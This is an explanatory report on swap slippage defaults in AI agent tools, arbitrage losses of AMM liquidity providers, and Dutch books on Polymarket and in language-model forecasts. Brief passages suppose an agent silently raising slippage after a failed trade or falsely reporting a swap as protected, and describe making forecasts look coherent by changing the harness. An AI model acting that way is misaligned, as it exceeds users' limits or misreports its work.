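Some interfaces now adjust the default automatically. In August 2026, Uniswap's web app chose a tolerance between 0.5% and 5% based on the network cost and the size of the swap, the two quantities in Heimbach and Wattenhofer's attack limit. In July, its wallet app used a range of 0.5% to 5.5%, and traders could enter their own value up to Uniswap's cap of 20%. In June, the Base app accepted custom values from 0.5% to 99%, according to Coinbase's *Swap advanced features*. At 99%, a trade could go through even if it returned a hundredth of the quoted amount.

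Jupiter, an exchange aggregator on Solana, had two default slippage settings in May 2026. Its main route estimated a tolerance for each trade, while the route for developers who build their own transactions used a fixed 0.5%. The estimate draws on past slippage and rises when more trades fail. This may bias it toward loose settings, because failed trades are easier to count than losses to sandwich attacks. A setting labeled "Auto" does not always adjust to the trade. At Sushi in late 2024, it was a fixed 0.5%.

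There seem to be no public figures for how many people change these settings in 2026. The 2023 data are the best guide, and they suggest that most people trading a familiar pair leave them unchanged.

### What an AI agent inherits

When an agent calls a swap tool without specifying a slippage tolerance, the tool applies its developer's default. Coinbase's swap service works this way, as do App Kit, a toolkit from the stablecoin company Circle, and solagent, a toolkit for agents on Solana.

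Base MCP, which connects assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to a user's wallet, instead relies on the model to pass on a slippage value recommended in its plugins' written instructions. Base's *KyberSwap Plugin* warns that the exchange's software assumes zero if the model omits the value, so most trades would fail. Base's *o1.exchange Plugin* makes the value compulsory.

| Tool | Default or recommended tolerance | Most that a 20,000 USDC order could lose to slippage |
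|---|---|---|
| Base's KyberSwap plugin, June 2026 | 0.5% for common pairs, 1% for others | 100 or 200 USDC |
| Coinbase's swap service, November 2026 | 1% | 200 USDC |
| Arc's App Kit, August 2026 | 3% | 600 USDC |
| solagent, version 0.1.12 | 3% | 600 USDC |
| Base's o1.exchange plugin, June 2026 | 3%, or 5–10% for volatile tokens | 600 USDC, or 1,000–2,000 USDC |

LI.FI's default slippage setting of 0.5% applies to each step of a route. A route that swaps tokens, moves them to another network and swaps again can therefore lose 1.5% in total, according to LI.FI's *How does slippage and toMinAmount works in routes with several steps*.

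Both Base plugins also have thresholds for involving the user. The KyberSwap instructions require the model to ask for confirmation above 1% and to give stronger warnings above 5% and 20%. The o1.exchange instructions require a warning above 5% and explicit confirmation above 10%, and tell the model to "never silently increase slippage." These rules matter most after a failed trade, when a model may try a higher tolerance to fix the problem. But they are only text in a prompt, which a model can fail to follow. Having the user approve each transaction is a stronger safeguard, although it helps only if the user checks the minimum amount. Hard limits in code, such as Uniswap's 20% cap or those that operators of a live fleet of agents enforced (described in a later section), apply whatever the model does.

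A setting may also do less than its name suggests. The o1.exchange plugin's "mevProtection" option has no effect on standard swaps, because only swaps that use a separate signing procedure go through the private relay. An agent could switch the option on for a standard swap and wrongly report that the trade was protected.

Predictable settings can help an attacker even when the order is hidden. In the model of *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026), an attacker can design a sandwich that works for every order size it considers possible. The attack's profitability depends on the pool's reserve, the slippage tolerance, the attacker's fixed cost and the smallest possible order, but not on the largest. An agent that always uses a published default tolerance and never trades less than a certain amount therefore reveals both its tolerance and its smallest possible order.

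An agent can avoid much of this by setting a minimum amount instead of a slippage percentage. App Kit lets developers specify the minimum a trade must return, which overrides the percentage. The minimum should be based on an outside price, because one calculated from a bad quote would still allow a bad trade. If ETH costs 2,000 USDC elsewhere, an agent could require at least 9.8 ETH for 20,000 USDC, which limits the combined cost of the pool fee, price impact and any attack to 2%. The same rule would have blocked the 2,000,000 USDC order that bought only 500 ETH.

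With the recommended settings, the same agent would risk 100 USDC on an order through the KyberSwap plugin and 600 USDC on the same order through the o1.exchange plugin. The difference would come from two sets of instructions that other people wrote, though someone who saw only the trades might conclude that the agent's attitude to losses was inconsistent.

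## What passive liquidity providers lose to arbitrage

A trader can refuse a bad price by setting the minimum amount they will accept in return, but a liquidity provider in an AMM can't, because the pool has to accept any trade that satisfies its formula. A passive provider deposits tokens and leaves them in the pool. The main cost is losses to arbitrageurs, who trade with the pool whenever its price falls behind the rest of the market.

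### How a quote goes stale

An AMM's price changes only when someone trades with it. Take the pool from the sandwich example, with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and suppose that ETH rises from 2,000 to 2,100 USDC on other exchanges. The pool still quotes 2,000. An arbitrageur can buy from it until its price also reaches 2,100, which happens when it holds about 975.9 ETH and 2,049,390 USDC. The arbitrageur has then paid 49,390 USDC for 24.1 ETH, which sells elsewhere for 50,610 USDC. Ignoring fees, the gain is 1,220 USDC, and it comes from the liquidity providers. (Competition passes much of it on to validators, but the providers lose it either way.)

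Market makers on ordinary exchanges have the same problem, since faster traders can trade against their old quotes after the price moves. But market makers can try to cancel those quotes in time, while a passive provider never tries to.

### Deriving the loss

Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing*, measure this cost by comparing the pool with an imaginary portfolio. The portfolio starts with the same tokens and always holds as much ETH as the pool, but it makes every trade at the outside price. Loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR) is the amount by which the pool falls behind. For a constant-product pool worth *V*, the loss from a small price move takes four steps to work out:

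1. When the pool's price matches the outside price *P*, half of the pool's value is in ETH. It therefore holds *V*/(2*P*) ETH.
2. Suppose the outside price rises by a small fraction *r* (0.01 for a 1% rise). The pool's ETH reserve is proportional to 1/√*P*, so it shrinks by a fraction of about *r*/2. The pool sells about *Vr*/(4*P*) ETH.
3. The pool's price climbs from *P* to *P*(1 + *r*) during the sale, so the average price is about *P*(1 + *r*/2). This is *Pr*/2 below the outside price.
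4. Multiplying the ETH sold by the shortfall per ETH gives *Vr*/(4*P*) × *Pr*/2 = *Vr*²/8.

If the price falls, the pool buys ETH at too high a price and loses the same amount, because *r*² is positive either way. Over a day of many small moves, the values of *r*² add up on average to the daily variance, which is the square of the volatility σ. The pool therefore loses this share of its value each day:

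LVR rate = σ² / 8

With a daily volatility of 5%, the rate is 0.0025/8, or 3.125 basis points (hundredths of a percent). That is 1,250 USDC a day for the example's pool, which is worth 4 million USDC, and about 11% of the pool's value over a year. A 0.30% fee covers the loss if daily trading volume is about 10% of the pool's value. The required volume rises quickly with volatility:

| Daily volatility | LVR per day | Volume needed at a 0.30% fee | Volume needed at a 0.05% fee |
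|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.8 basis points | 2.6% of the pool | 16% of the pool |
| 5% | 3.1 basis points | 10% of the pool | 63% of the pool |
| 10% | 12.5 basis points | 42% of the pool | 250% of the pool |

The rate also depends on the pool's design. A pool that keeps 80% of its value in one token and 20% in the other loses 0.08σ² a day instead of 0.125σ², because it trades less when the price moves. Uniswap v3 lets providers concentrate their tokens in a chosen price range. While the price stays in that range, a provider can earn the same fees and lose the same dollar amount on a smaller deposit, so both are larger as a percentage of the deposit.

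The benchmark portfolio is assumed to trade for free, which no real investor can do. *Loss-versus-rebalancing with external proportional transaction costs* (2026) shows that if the benchmark has to pay the cost of trading outside the pool, LVR can be zero even when the pool charges no fee. A provider whose alternative is to rebalance by hand on an expensive exchange therefore gives up less than σ²/8.

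### Impermanent loss

Many providers instead look at impermanent loss, which compares the pool with simply holding the tokens they deposited. The name comes from the fact that the loss disappears if the price returns to where it started. LVR never disappears, as two possible price paths for the example's pool show:

| Price of ETH in USDC | Impermanent loss | LVR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, then 2,100, then 2,000 | 0 USDC | 2,410 USDC |
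| 2,000, then 2,100, then 2,200 | 4,765 USDC | 2,355 USDC |
| Average of the two | 2,382 USDC | 2,382 USDC |

On the first path, the pool sells 24.1 ETH on the way up and buys it back on the way down. At outside prices, these trades would have earned 100 USDC per ETH, or 2,410 USDC. The pool earns nothing, because it sells and buys at the same average price. On the second path, impermanent loss also includes the gain the pool missed by selling some of its ETH before the second rise. Arbitrageurs don't cause this missed gain, because the imaginary portfolio sold the same ETH and missed it too.

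The averages match because the price in this example is equally likely to move in either direction. Milionis and colleagues prove more generally that the two measures have the same expected value if prices have no expected drift, but impermanent loss also includes a bet on the direction of the price.

Milionis and colleagues studied the ETH-USDC pool on Uniswap v2, the older version without price ranges, from August 2021 to July 2022. The pool returned −6.2% a year, mostly because ETH fell, but fees minus LVR came to +8.2% a year. Changes in the price of ETH accounted for 99.991% of the variance in returns, so providers who judged the pool by their account balance would have learned almost nothing about whether the fees were sufficient. The 8.2% is before hedging costs, which would have reduced what a provider could earn.

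### Fees and block times

The σ²/8 formula assumes that arbitrageurs pay no fee and can trade at any moment. With a 0.30% fee, they have no reason to trade until the outside price is more than 0.30% away from the pool's, and they can act only when there is a new block. Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, show that their profit is then roughly LVR multiplied by the share of blocks in which they find a profitable trade:

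share of blocks = 1 / (1 + fee / typical price move in half a block interval)

At 5% daily volatility and with Ethereum's 12-second blocks, the price typically moves about 0.04% in six seconds. Of the 1,250 USDC a day in the example, arbitrageurs would keep 12.3% (about 154 USDC) with a 0.30% fee and 45.6% (about 570 USDC) with a 0.05% fee.

Arbitrageurs pay the rest of the 1,250 USDC to the pool as fees, so the volume in the 10% rule includes their trades. At a 0.30% fee, the pool breaks even with about 417,000 USDC of daily volume, of which arbitrageurs supply about 365,000 USDC. Ordinary traders have to supply only the remaining 51,000 USDC or so, about 1.3% of the pool's value.

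*From Impermanent Loss to Sustainable Gain* (2026) describes a small experiment on Polygon, another blockchain, that supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, the researchers ran two pools of $3,000 each that only their own arbitrage bot could use. The bot traded more often in the pool without a fee.

Faster blocks also help providers because the price has less time to move between blocks. For the 0.05% fee, the formula predicts that the share of blocks with arbitrage falls from 45.6% to about 25% when blocks arrive every two seconds, as on Base. Arbitrageurs trade more often because there are six times as many blocks, but each trade is much smaller and their total profit falls by almost half.

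Shorter block times reduce providers' losses less with real prices than the model predicts. Fritsch and Canidio (2024), in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, simulated pools that traded only with arbitrageurs, using Binance prices from June to November 2023. Cutting the block time from 12 seconds to 100 milliseconds reduced losses by 20% to 70%, depending on the pair. The formula predicts a reduction of over 80% for a 0.05% fee at 5% volatility. The difference is probably due in part to the model's assumption that prices change smoothly. Real prices sometimes jump by more than the fee, and faster blocks do little to reduce the losses from those jumps.

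### Which pools cover their losses

Fritsch and Canidio also compared fees with arbitrage losses for 2022 and 2023. In most of the largest v3 pools, fees did not cover the losses. Fees in the 0.05% ETH-USDC pool, the busiest on Uniswap for most of that time, covered about 80% of its losses. In some pools for less traded tokens, fees exceeded losses by up to 50%, and in v2 pools fees were about three times losses during the second year.

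*The Price of Liquidity* (2025) reports better results for the same ETH-USDC pool, with LVR about 3% below fees over 30-day periods in 2023 and 2024, which is close to break-even. The two studies overlap for only one year and calculate losses differently, so the pool's result for those three years was somewhere between a clear shortfall and a very small profit.

The newest figures cover February to November 2025. Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All LPs Are Equal*, valued what each pool received and paid out in every swap at Binance prices 15 seconds later. Their results include fees but not gas. For ETH-USDC pools, the gain or loss per $10,000 traded was:

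| Pool | Ethereum | Arbitrum | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2, 0.30% fee | +$9.32 | +$19.15 | +$20.82 |
| v3, 0.05% fee | −$1.15 | −$0.73 | −$0.68 |
| v4, 0.05% fee | −$3.03 | −$1.43 | −$0.98 |

For every $10,000 traded in Ethereum's v3 pool, liquidity providers earned $5 in fees and lost $6.15 on the price. Fees covered about 81% of the loss, almost the same share that Fritsch and Canidio had found two to three years earlier. The pool lost $5.4 million in ten months. Ethereum's v2 pool gained $0.9 million, but it handled about a fiftieth as much volume.

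Across the pairs studied, all five Uniswap v2 pools made money, compared with seven of 17 v3 pools and two of 16 v4 pools. Most of the researchers work at Uniswap Labs, which develops the protocol, so a bias against the newer versions seems unlikely.

Passive providers did worse than these totals suggest. In v3 and v4, an active provider can add liquidity just before a large swap, collect most of the fee, and withdraw immediately. Passive providers share the fees from such swaps but bear the arbitrage losses alone. When Sadeghi and colleagues removed positions that lasted no more than 20 seconds, only three v3 pools and one v4 pool still had a positive result. All four were on Ethereum and charged 0.30%, and only one was clearly above zero given the statistical uncertainty.

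The higher fee alone doesn't guarantee a profit. Ethereum's v3 pool for ETH-USDC with a 0.30% fee lost $0.71 per $10,000, while the v2 pool with the same fee gained $9.32. Fritsch and Canidio suggested that active providers take fees from passive ones in v3. That may explain part of the gap they found, but shifting fees among providers can't explain why the v3 pool as a whole lost money. The more likely reason is that arbitrageurs make up a larger share of its volume.

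### Designs that reduce the loss

The simplest remedy is a fee that changes with the market. *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2025) proposes a low fee that competes with centralized exchanges in normal times and a higher one during extreme volatility. Alexander and Fritz (2024), in *Fees in AMMs*, favor charging different fees for buying and selling, depending on which way the price is moving. Both proposals are meant to charge arbitrageurs more without driving away ordinary traders, whose fees make the pool worthwhile. The evidence comes mainly from models. *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026), for example, tests its fee rule on simulated data.

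Another approach is to sell the right to arbitrage the pool. *am-AMM* (2024) analyzes a design in which bidders compete to become the pool's manager and pay rent to the liquidity providers. The manager sets the fee and keeps all the fee revenue, so it effectively trades for free and can profit from price moves too small for others to profit from after paying the fee. In the example's pool, that arbitrage would be worth up to 1,250 USDC a day, and competing bidders should offer most of it as rent. The paper proves that such a pool attracts more liquidity in equilibrium than any pool with a fixed fee. But the proof assumes that competition leaves the manager with no profit. If only a few firms are good at this arbitrage, they can bid less and keep the difference.

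Batch designs remove the stale price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, describes a design in which the pool collects trades into a batch and executes them all at the price the pool reaches after the batch. An arbitrageur who moves the price from 2,000 to 2,100 then pays 2,100 for every ETH instead of an average of 2,049, and makes no profit selling it elsewhere at 2,100. In theory, this eliminates both LVR and sandwich attacks.

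Milionis and colleagues point out that a pool could also copy the outside price from a data feed. This would protect providers only as long as the feed is accurate, and anyone who could manipulate the feed could take far more from the pool than an ordinary arbitrageur.

Some live evidence comes from pools that change the target share of each token over time and rely on arbitrageurs to make the trades. *Pools as Portfolios* (2026) reports that two such pools, one on Ethereum and one on a rollup, outperformed a portfolio that made the same changes on a centralized exchange at realistic costs. The rollup pool also beat the cost-free benchmark. But these figures combine the effects of the investment strategy and cheap execution, so they don't show how much of the gain came from lower arbitrage losses.

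### Is providing liquidity a mistake?

The example's pool finished with the same 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC it started with, plus any fees, even though arbitrageurs took 2,410 USDC from it while the price rose to 2,100 and fell back. The arbitrage was therefore not a money pump, which would have left the pool with less than it started with. No cycle of trades can do that to a constant-product pool, because each trade must leave the product of the two reserves at least as large as before.

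The pool trades consistently, as if it had fixed preferences between ETH and USDC that never form a circle. Milionis and colleagues note that its position has the same mathematical form as that of a consumer moving along a single indifference curve, a set of bundles the consumer values equally. The pool loses to arbitrageurs because its price is out of date, so greater consistency would not help.

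Depositing tokens in a pool resembles selling an option, because liquidity providers let others trade at an old price in return for fees. *Fee Implied Volatility on Uniswap v3* (2026) describes the fees as the premium for this option and LVR as its cost. A provider can rationally accept losses to arbitrageurs if the fees are high enough, just as an insurer accepts claims in return for premiums. In 2025, fees were high enough in the v2 pools that Sadeghi and colleagues measured, but too low in most of the v3 and v4 pools.

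Deposits in the second group need another explanation. Some providers may want to hold both tokens and have no cheap way to rebalance them. Others may receive rewards that don't appear in the swap data. Many have probably overestimated their returns, which is easy to do when they can see their fees but not their LVR, and when most changes in their account balance come from the price of ETH. An AI agent that picks pools by their advertised fee income would make the same error.

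An agent with perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences can still overestimate returns. Showing that a provider is incoherent would require evidence that its choices conflict, such as supplying liquidity for a low expected fee while refusing a higher premium for an option with the same payoffs and risks. The swap records in these studies show what the provider lost, but they don't include the offers it turned down.

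## Incoherent probabilities and Dutch books in prediction markets

Prediction markets come closer than swap records to showing what traders believe, because market prices are roughly probabilities. On Polymarket, whose trades settle on the Polygon blockchain, people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 45 cents suggests a probability of about 45%. When events are logically connected, their prices can contradict each other, and a trader can sometimes make a sure profit from the contradiction. Such a trade is a Dutch book against the market's prices rather than against one agent's stated odds.

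### How three prices produce a sure profit

For each question on Polymarket, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't, so one of each always pays $1 in total. Anyone can split a dollar into such a pair or merge the pair back into a dollar, according to Polymarket's documentation.

An election between candidates A, B and C has three of these yes-or-no questions, one for each candidate, and only one candidate can win. In total, one YES share on each candidate pays $1, and one NO share on each pays $2 because two candidates lose. With *n* candidates, a full set of NO shares pays *n* − 1 dollars.

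Suppose the three YES shares cost 45, 30 and 20 cents, or 95 cents together. A trader who buys 100 of each pays $95 and collects $100 whoever wins. Fees reduce the profit. Under the rules that Polymarket applied until 20 November 2026, only takers, who accept an offer already on the exchange, paid a fee:

fee = number of shares × rate × price × (1 − price)

The rate was 0.04 for politics, 0.05 for sports, 0.07 for crypto and zero for geopolitics.

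| Purchase | Price per share | Cost of 100 shares | Fee at the politics rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES on A | $0.45 | $45 | $0.99 |
| YES on B | $0.30 | $30 | $0.84 |
| YES on C | $0.20 | $20 | $0.64 |
| Total | $0.95 | $95 | $2.47 |

The trader makes $2.53. At the crypto rate, the fees would be $4.32 and the profit only 68 cents. Fees therefore allow prices to stay somewhat inconsistent. At the politics rate, the trade is profitable only if the three prices add up to less than about 97.5 cents.

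A trader can also profit when YES shares are too expensive. Suppose buyers are offering 48, 32 and 25 cents for them, or $1.05 together. A trader can then buy the NO shares for 52, 68 and 75 cents. The full set costs $1.95 but will pay $2. On 100 sets, the trader makes $5 before fees and $2.38 after.

### Getting the money back before settlement

Both profits are certain once the trader holds all the shares, but the trader may wait a long time for the money. The YES trader has spent $97.47, including fees, to make $2.53, a return of 2.6%. If the election is a year away, a savings account might pay more. The NO trader ties up about twice as much money for a similar profit and earns only 1.2%. With ten candidates, each set of NO shares would cost about nine dollars.

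For NO shares, Polymarket has removed the wait. A program called the NegRisk Adapter lets traders exchange them for other shares and cash before the result is known. In the simplest case, Polymarket explains, one NO share on any candidate becomes one YES share on every other candidate. Several NO shares also release cash. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, show why with an event that has three outcomes:

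| Winner | NO on A plus NO on B | $1 plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 + $1 = $1 | $1 + $0 = $1 |
| B | $1 + $0 = $1 | $1 + $0 = $1 |
| C | $1 + $1 = $2 | $1 + $1 = $2 |

The two columns are equal no matter who wins, so the adapter can swap one for the other without losing money. In general, it converts one NO share on each of *k* outcomes into *k* − 1 dollars plus one YES share on each remaining outcome.

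In the example, the trader could buy 100 NO shares on A and 100 on B for $120, convert them into $100 plus 100 YES shares on C, and sell the shares on C for $25. The profit after fees is still $2.38, but the trader can receive the money within seconds and reuse it.

Polymarket has no equivalent conversion for YES shares. In November 2026, its documentation still described only the conversion from NO to YES. Someone who buys a full set of YES shares for 95 cents must hold it until settlement or hope to sell it at a higher price.

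### Why two estimates of the profits differ so much

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made $39.6 million from inconsistent prices in Polymarket markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. It distinguishes two kinds of arbitrage. Market rebalancing arbitrage uses shares within one market, either the YES and NO shares on a single question or the shares on several mutually exclusive outcomes. Combinatorial arbitrage uses two logically connected markets, such as one on who wins a state and another on the winning margin.

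| Shares involved | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Several exclusive outcomes in one market | $29.0 million |
| Two connected markets | Under $0.1 million |

Usable connections between markets were rare and hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a DeepSeek language model to examine 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 American elections. It labelled 1,576 pairs as dependent, but only 13 remained after a formal check and a manual review.

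Gebele and colleagues estimated a much smaller total profit, $1.12 million, over a longer period. They examined 32,702 events and 259 million trades, along with a small sample from Polymarket's early years. About $1.086 million of the profit came through the adapter, and only $32,283 came from full sets that traders could hold until settlement. For the twelve months that Saguillo and colleagues studied, Gebele and colleagues estimated $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier figure.

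Gebele and colleagues leave out the $10.6 million from YES and NO shares on the same question, which explains part of the gap. Polymarket runs a single order book (a list of offers to buy and sell) for both shares. An offer to buy YES at 40 cents automatically appears as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, so the prices of the two shares should always be consistent. Gebele and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the order books for a week in May 2026 from 308 million messages, and found 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to the data feed.

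Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, also found very few cases. They counted seven usable episodes, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds, in 3,042 basketball markets in February and March 2026. Their software checked each market only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so it would have missed many shorter ones. Even so, traders seem unlikely to have made $10.6 million by finding both shares on sale at once for less than $1 combined. Many probably bought the two shares at different times, or were market makers who bought each share cheaply from someone in a hurry to sell.

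The time limits explain much of the remaining gap. Saguillo and colleagues combine a trader's purchases if they fall within 950 blocks of each other. That is about half an hour, since Polygon produces a block roughly every two seconds, though they describe it as about an hour. Suppose the YES shares on A, B and C cost 50, 30 and 20 cents, and a trader buys B and C. Twenty minutes later, A has fallen to 40 cents while B and C have risen to 60 cents together, and the trader buys A. The full set cost 90 cents and will pay $1, but the prices added up to $1 the whole time. The trader took a risk for 20 minutes and was lucky. If A had risen instead, the trader would have lost money, and an estimate of arbitrage profits would not have counted that loss.

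Saguillo and colleagues also count trades that leave out unlikely outcomes, and estimate what the missing shares would have cost. A trader may sensibly ignore a candidate with a 1% chance, but the profit is then no longer certain.

Gebele and colleagues use stricter criteria. They count a conversion only if the trader acquired all the NO shares in the preceding five blocks, or about ten seconds. They count a set held for settlement only if it covers every outcome and the trader completed it within ten minutes. Their total is therefore the better estimate of profit from Dutch books in the strict sense, but it misses traders who exploited a real inconsistency more slowly.

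Even this total includes some estimated value as well as cash. Conversions of complete sets of NO shares, which return only dollars, made $205,531. The other conversions returned some YES shares. If a trader didn't sell or redeem these within about five minutes, Gebele and colleagues valued them at the estimated asking price, which is slightly more than the trader could have got by selling immediately.

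They also excluded $381,748 that three wallets made from 75 conversions in seven minutes on 12 December 2025. The market price stayed close to 50 cents before and after, so they suspect that related wallets were passing money to each other. Including these conversions would have raised the total by about a third.

### Where inconsistent prices survive

Gebele and colleagues also examined order books from sampled hours in April and May 2026, because past trades don't show prices that were available but that no one traded at. After fees, they found 2,098 episodes in which YES shares were too cheap compared with NO shares and only 36 in which NO shares were too cheap. Inconsistent prices were about 58 times as common on the side where traders can't convert their shares.

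The adapter is the most likely reason. Until late 2022, Polymarket used automated market makers and had no converter. In a sample of 51 events from that time, the two kinds of episode were about equally common. This comparison can't isolate the adapter's effect, because the whole trading system, the volume and the kinds of events also changed. But a general improvement in trading would not by itself explain why one side became so much more consistent than the other.

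Of 624 inconsistencies whose timing Gebele and colleagues examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Nearly all of these must have been on the YES side, because NO-side inconsistencies were so rare. Among the shorter ones, the median duration was about 16 seconds on the YES side and 8 seconds on the NO side. The NO-side median comes from only five episodes, so it is weak evidence on whether the adapter speeds up corrections.

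Some of the YES-side gaps may reflect the delay before settlement rather than pricing errors. A full set of YES shares pays $1 only at settlement. If traders can earn 4% elsewhere, they have no reason to pay more than about 96 cents for a set that settles in a year, so prices that add up to 96 cents can be consistent with probabilities that add up to 100%. This explanation doesn't apply on the NO side, because the adapter lets a trader turn a full set of NO shares into cash immediately.

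Traders seem to compete for the remaining conversions. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, around 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Unprofitable conversions also became more common.

The adapter also can't connect separate markets, so their prices can be inconsistent with each other. A basketball team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a share on the team winning by that margin should never cost more than a share on it winning at all. Cheng and colleagues found 290 episodes in which it did, mostly in the final minutes of games, when one market had probably reacted to a basket before the other. A trader could then buy a share on the team winning and a share against it winning by at least two points, and at least one of them would be sure to pay.

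These episodes lasted longer than those within single markets, with a median of 16 seconds, but yielded little profit. A trader who put at most $100 into each would have made $560 in total across 173 games. In 77% of the episodes, the offers were too small to absorb even $100. Polymarket charged no fees on these games at the time, but Pine Analytics reported in *Polymarket Fee Rollout* that Polymarket would extend fees to nearly all categories on 30 March 2026. At the sports rate of 0.05, fees would wipe out the median profit of about 1% unless one of the two shares cost more than about 89 cents.

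Gebele and colleagues built a prototype that converts shares in both directions. It uses about 63,000 more units of gas than the existing conversion, a small increase for events with many outcomes. The harder problem is that Polymarket sometimes reserves empty places for candidates who may enter a race later. An empty place can't win, so a NO share on it is certain to pay out, and a converter that issued these shares would give away money. Polymarket would first need a fixed list of the real outcomes.

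If Polymarket adopted a two-way converter, the change would provide a much better test than the comparison with its early years. The converter should shrink gaps on the YES side but not those between separate markets. Other exchanges already offer partial substitutes. Hyperliquid lets traders reach the same result by combining several operations. Kalshi releases some of the money tied up in offsetting positions but doesn't let traders exchange those positions for new shares.

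### Consistent traders, inconsistent prices

When prices on Polymarket don't add up, it is tempting to conclude that somebody's beliefs don't either. But a market price comes from many traders, and they can produce an inconsistent set of prices even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three traders have these beliefs about the election, and each follows only one of the three questions:

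| Trader | A wins | B wins | C wins | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% | Sells YES on A at 42 cents |
| 2 | 47% | 28% | 25% | Sells YES on B at 30 cents |
| 3 | 47% | 35% | 18% | Sells YES on C at 20 cents |

Each trader's probabilities add up to 100%, and each expects to make two cents per share. An arbitrageur can nevertheless buy all three shares for 92 cents and be certain of receiving $1. The sellers lose eight cents as a group, but none has accepted a sure loss, because two will keep what they were paid and only the third will owe a dollar. The arbitrageur has exploited their disagreement and the fact that none of them was watching all three prices.

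If the losses continue, any one of these sellers may go broke or improve, but improving would take better information or more attention, not more consistent preferences. The basketball episodes are similar, because a market maker who is slow to change one of two prices after a basket has an out-of-date offer, much like a liquidity provider in an AMM.

A researcher looking for an inconsistent trader would have to find a single wallet that sold all the outcomes of an event for less than $1 in total, in too short a time for the news to change. This should be possible, because the blockchain records the buyer and seller of each trade. But both Polymarket studies followed the wallets that collected the profits, not the ones that supplied the underpriced shares. In the most extreme trade that Saguillo and colleagues describe, one account bought both YES and NO on the same question for less than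 two cents each and made $58,983. If one person sold both, they may have been inconsistent, made a typing error, or meant to send the buyer money.

### Testing language models for Dutch books

With a language model, researchers can ask for the probabilities directly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this for 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a certain range. The ranges overlapped, so the answers had to be consistent with each other. Each model answered 14 such questions per stock and date, in separate sessions and without seeing its other answers.

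Andrews and Sarkar then calculated how much a bettor could be certain to win at the model's stated odds. The bettor chooses a stake *b*ᵢ for each event, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it, with the sizes of all the stakes adding up to at most 1. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under constraints of this kind, finds the stakes that make the worst possible result as good as it can be:

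guaranteed profit = max over stakes of [min over outcomes *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ × (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The result is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are coherent, and computing it doesn't require knowing what the stock did.

In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave these answers, with returns measured in standard deviations:

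| Next day's return | Probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy one third of a unit |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy one third of a unit |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell one third of a unit |

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor gains a third of the difference, or about 0.0111, whatever the stock does. This number also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 would make them agree, and no smaller set of changes would.

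The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B's figure was about 40 times the most that rounding could produce. The more coherent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts, but the differences in accuracy were far smaller. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent.

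Andrews and Sarkar ran most of their further tests on GPT-OSS-120B. They added a short note from the user that should not have affected the coherence of the answers, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes made the answers less coherent. Incoherence increased the most, up to about tenfold, when the user felt optimistic or claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of 70%. A relevant news headline also made the answers less coherent.

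The model gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence. Asking all 14 questions at once reduced the guaranteed profit to little more than rounding error. An operator could therefore make an agent's forecasts look much more coherent by changing how the harness asks for them, without changing the model.

### What would happen if such a model traded

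The models in this study never traded, so the guaranteed profits measure how incoherent their probabilities were, not money anyone made. How much an incoherent model would lose on an exchange depends on whether it accepts other traders' prices or offers its own.

Suppose the three ranges in the example trade at consistent prices of 41, 39 and 80 cents. An agent with the probabilities 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 would consider the first two shares slightly expensive and the third slightly cheap. It would buy NO on the first two for 59 and 61 cents and YES on the third for 80 cents. The three shares cost $2 and pay exactly $2 whatever happens, so the agent breaks even before fees. At a fee rate of 0.04, it loses $2.56 on 100 shares of each.

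This sure loss comes from incoherence, but it is small and no arbitrageur collects it. It would be no larger per share if the agent's probabilities were much further apart, because the agent still trades at the market's consistent prices. The agent's total losses could grow if its estimates kept changing. If a stray remark in one prompt raised an estimate and a later prompt lowered it, the agent might buy shares and then sell them back, paying fees and the bid-ask spread each time.

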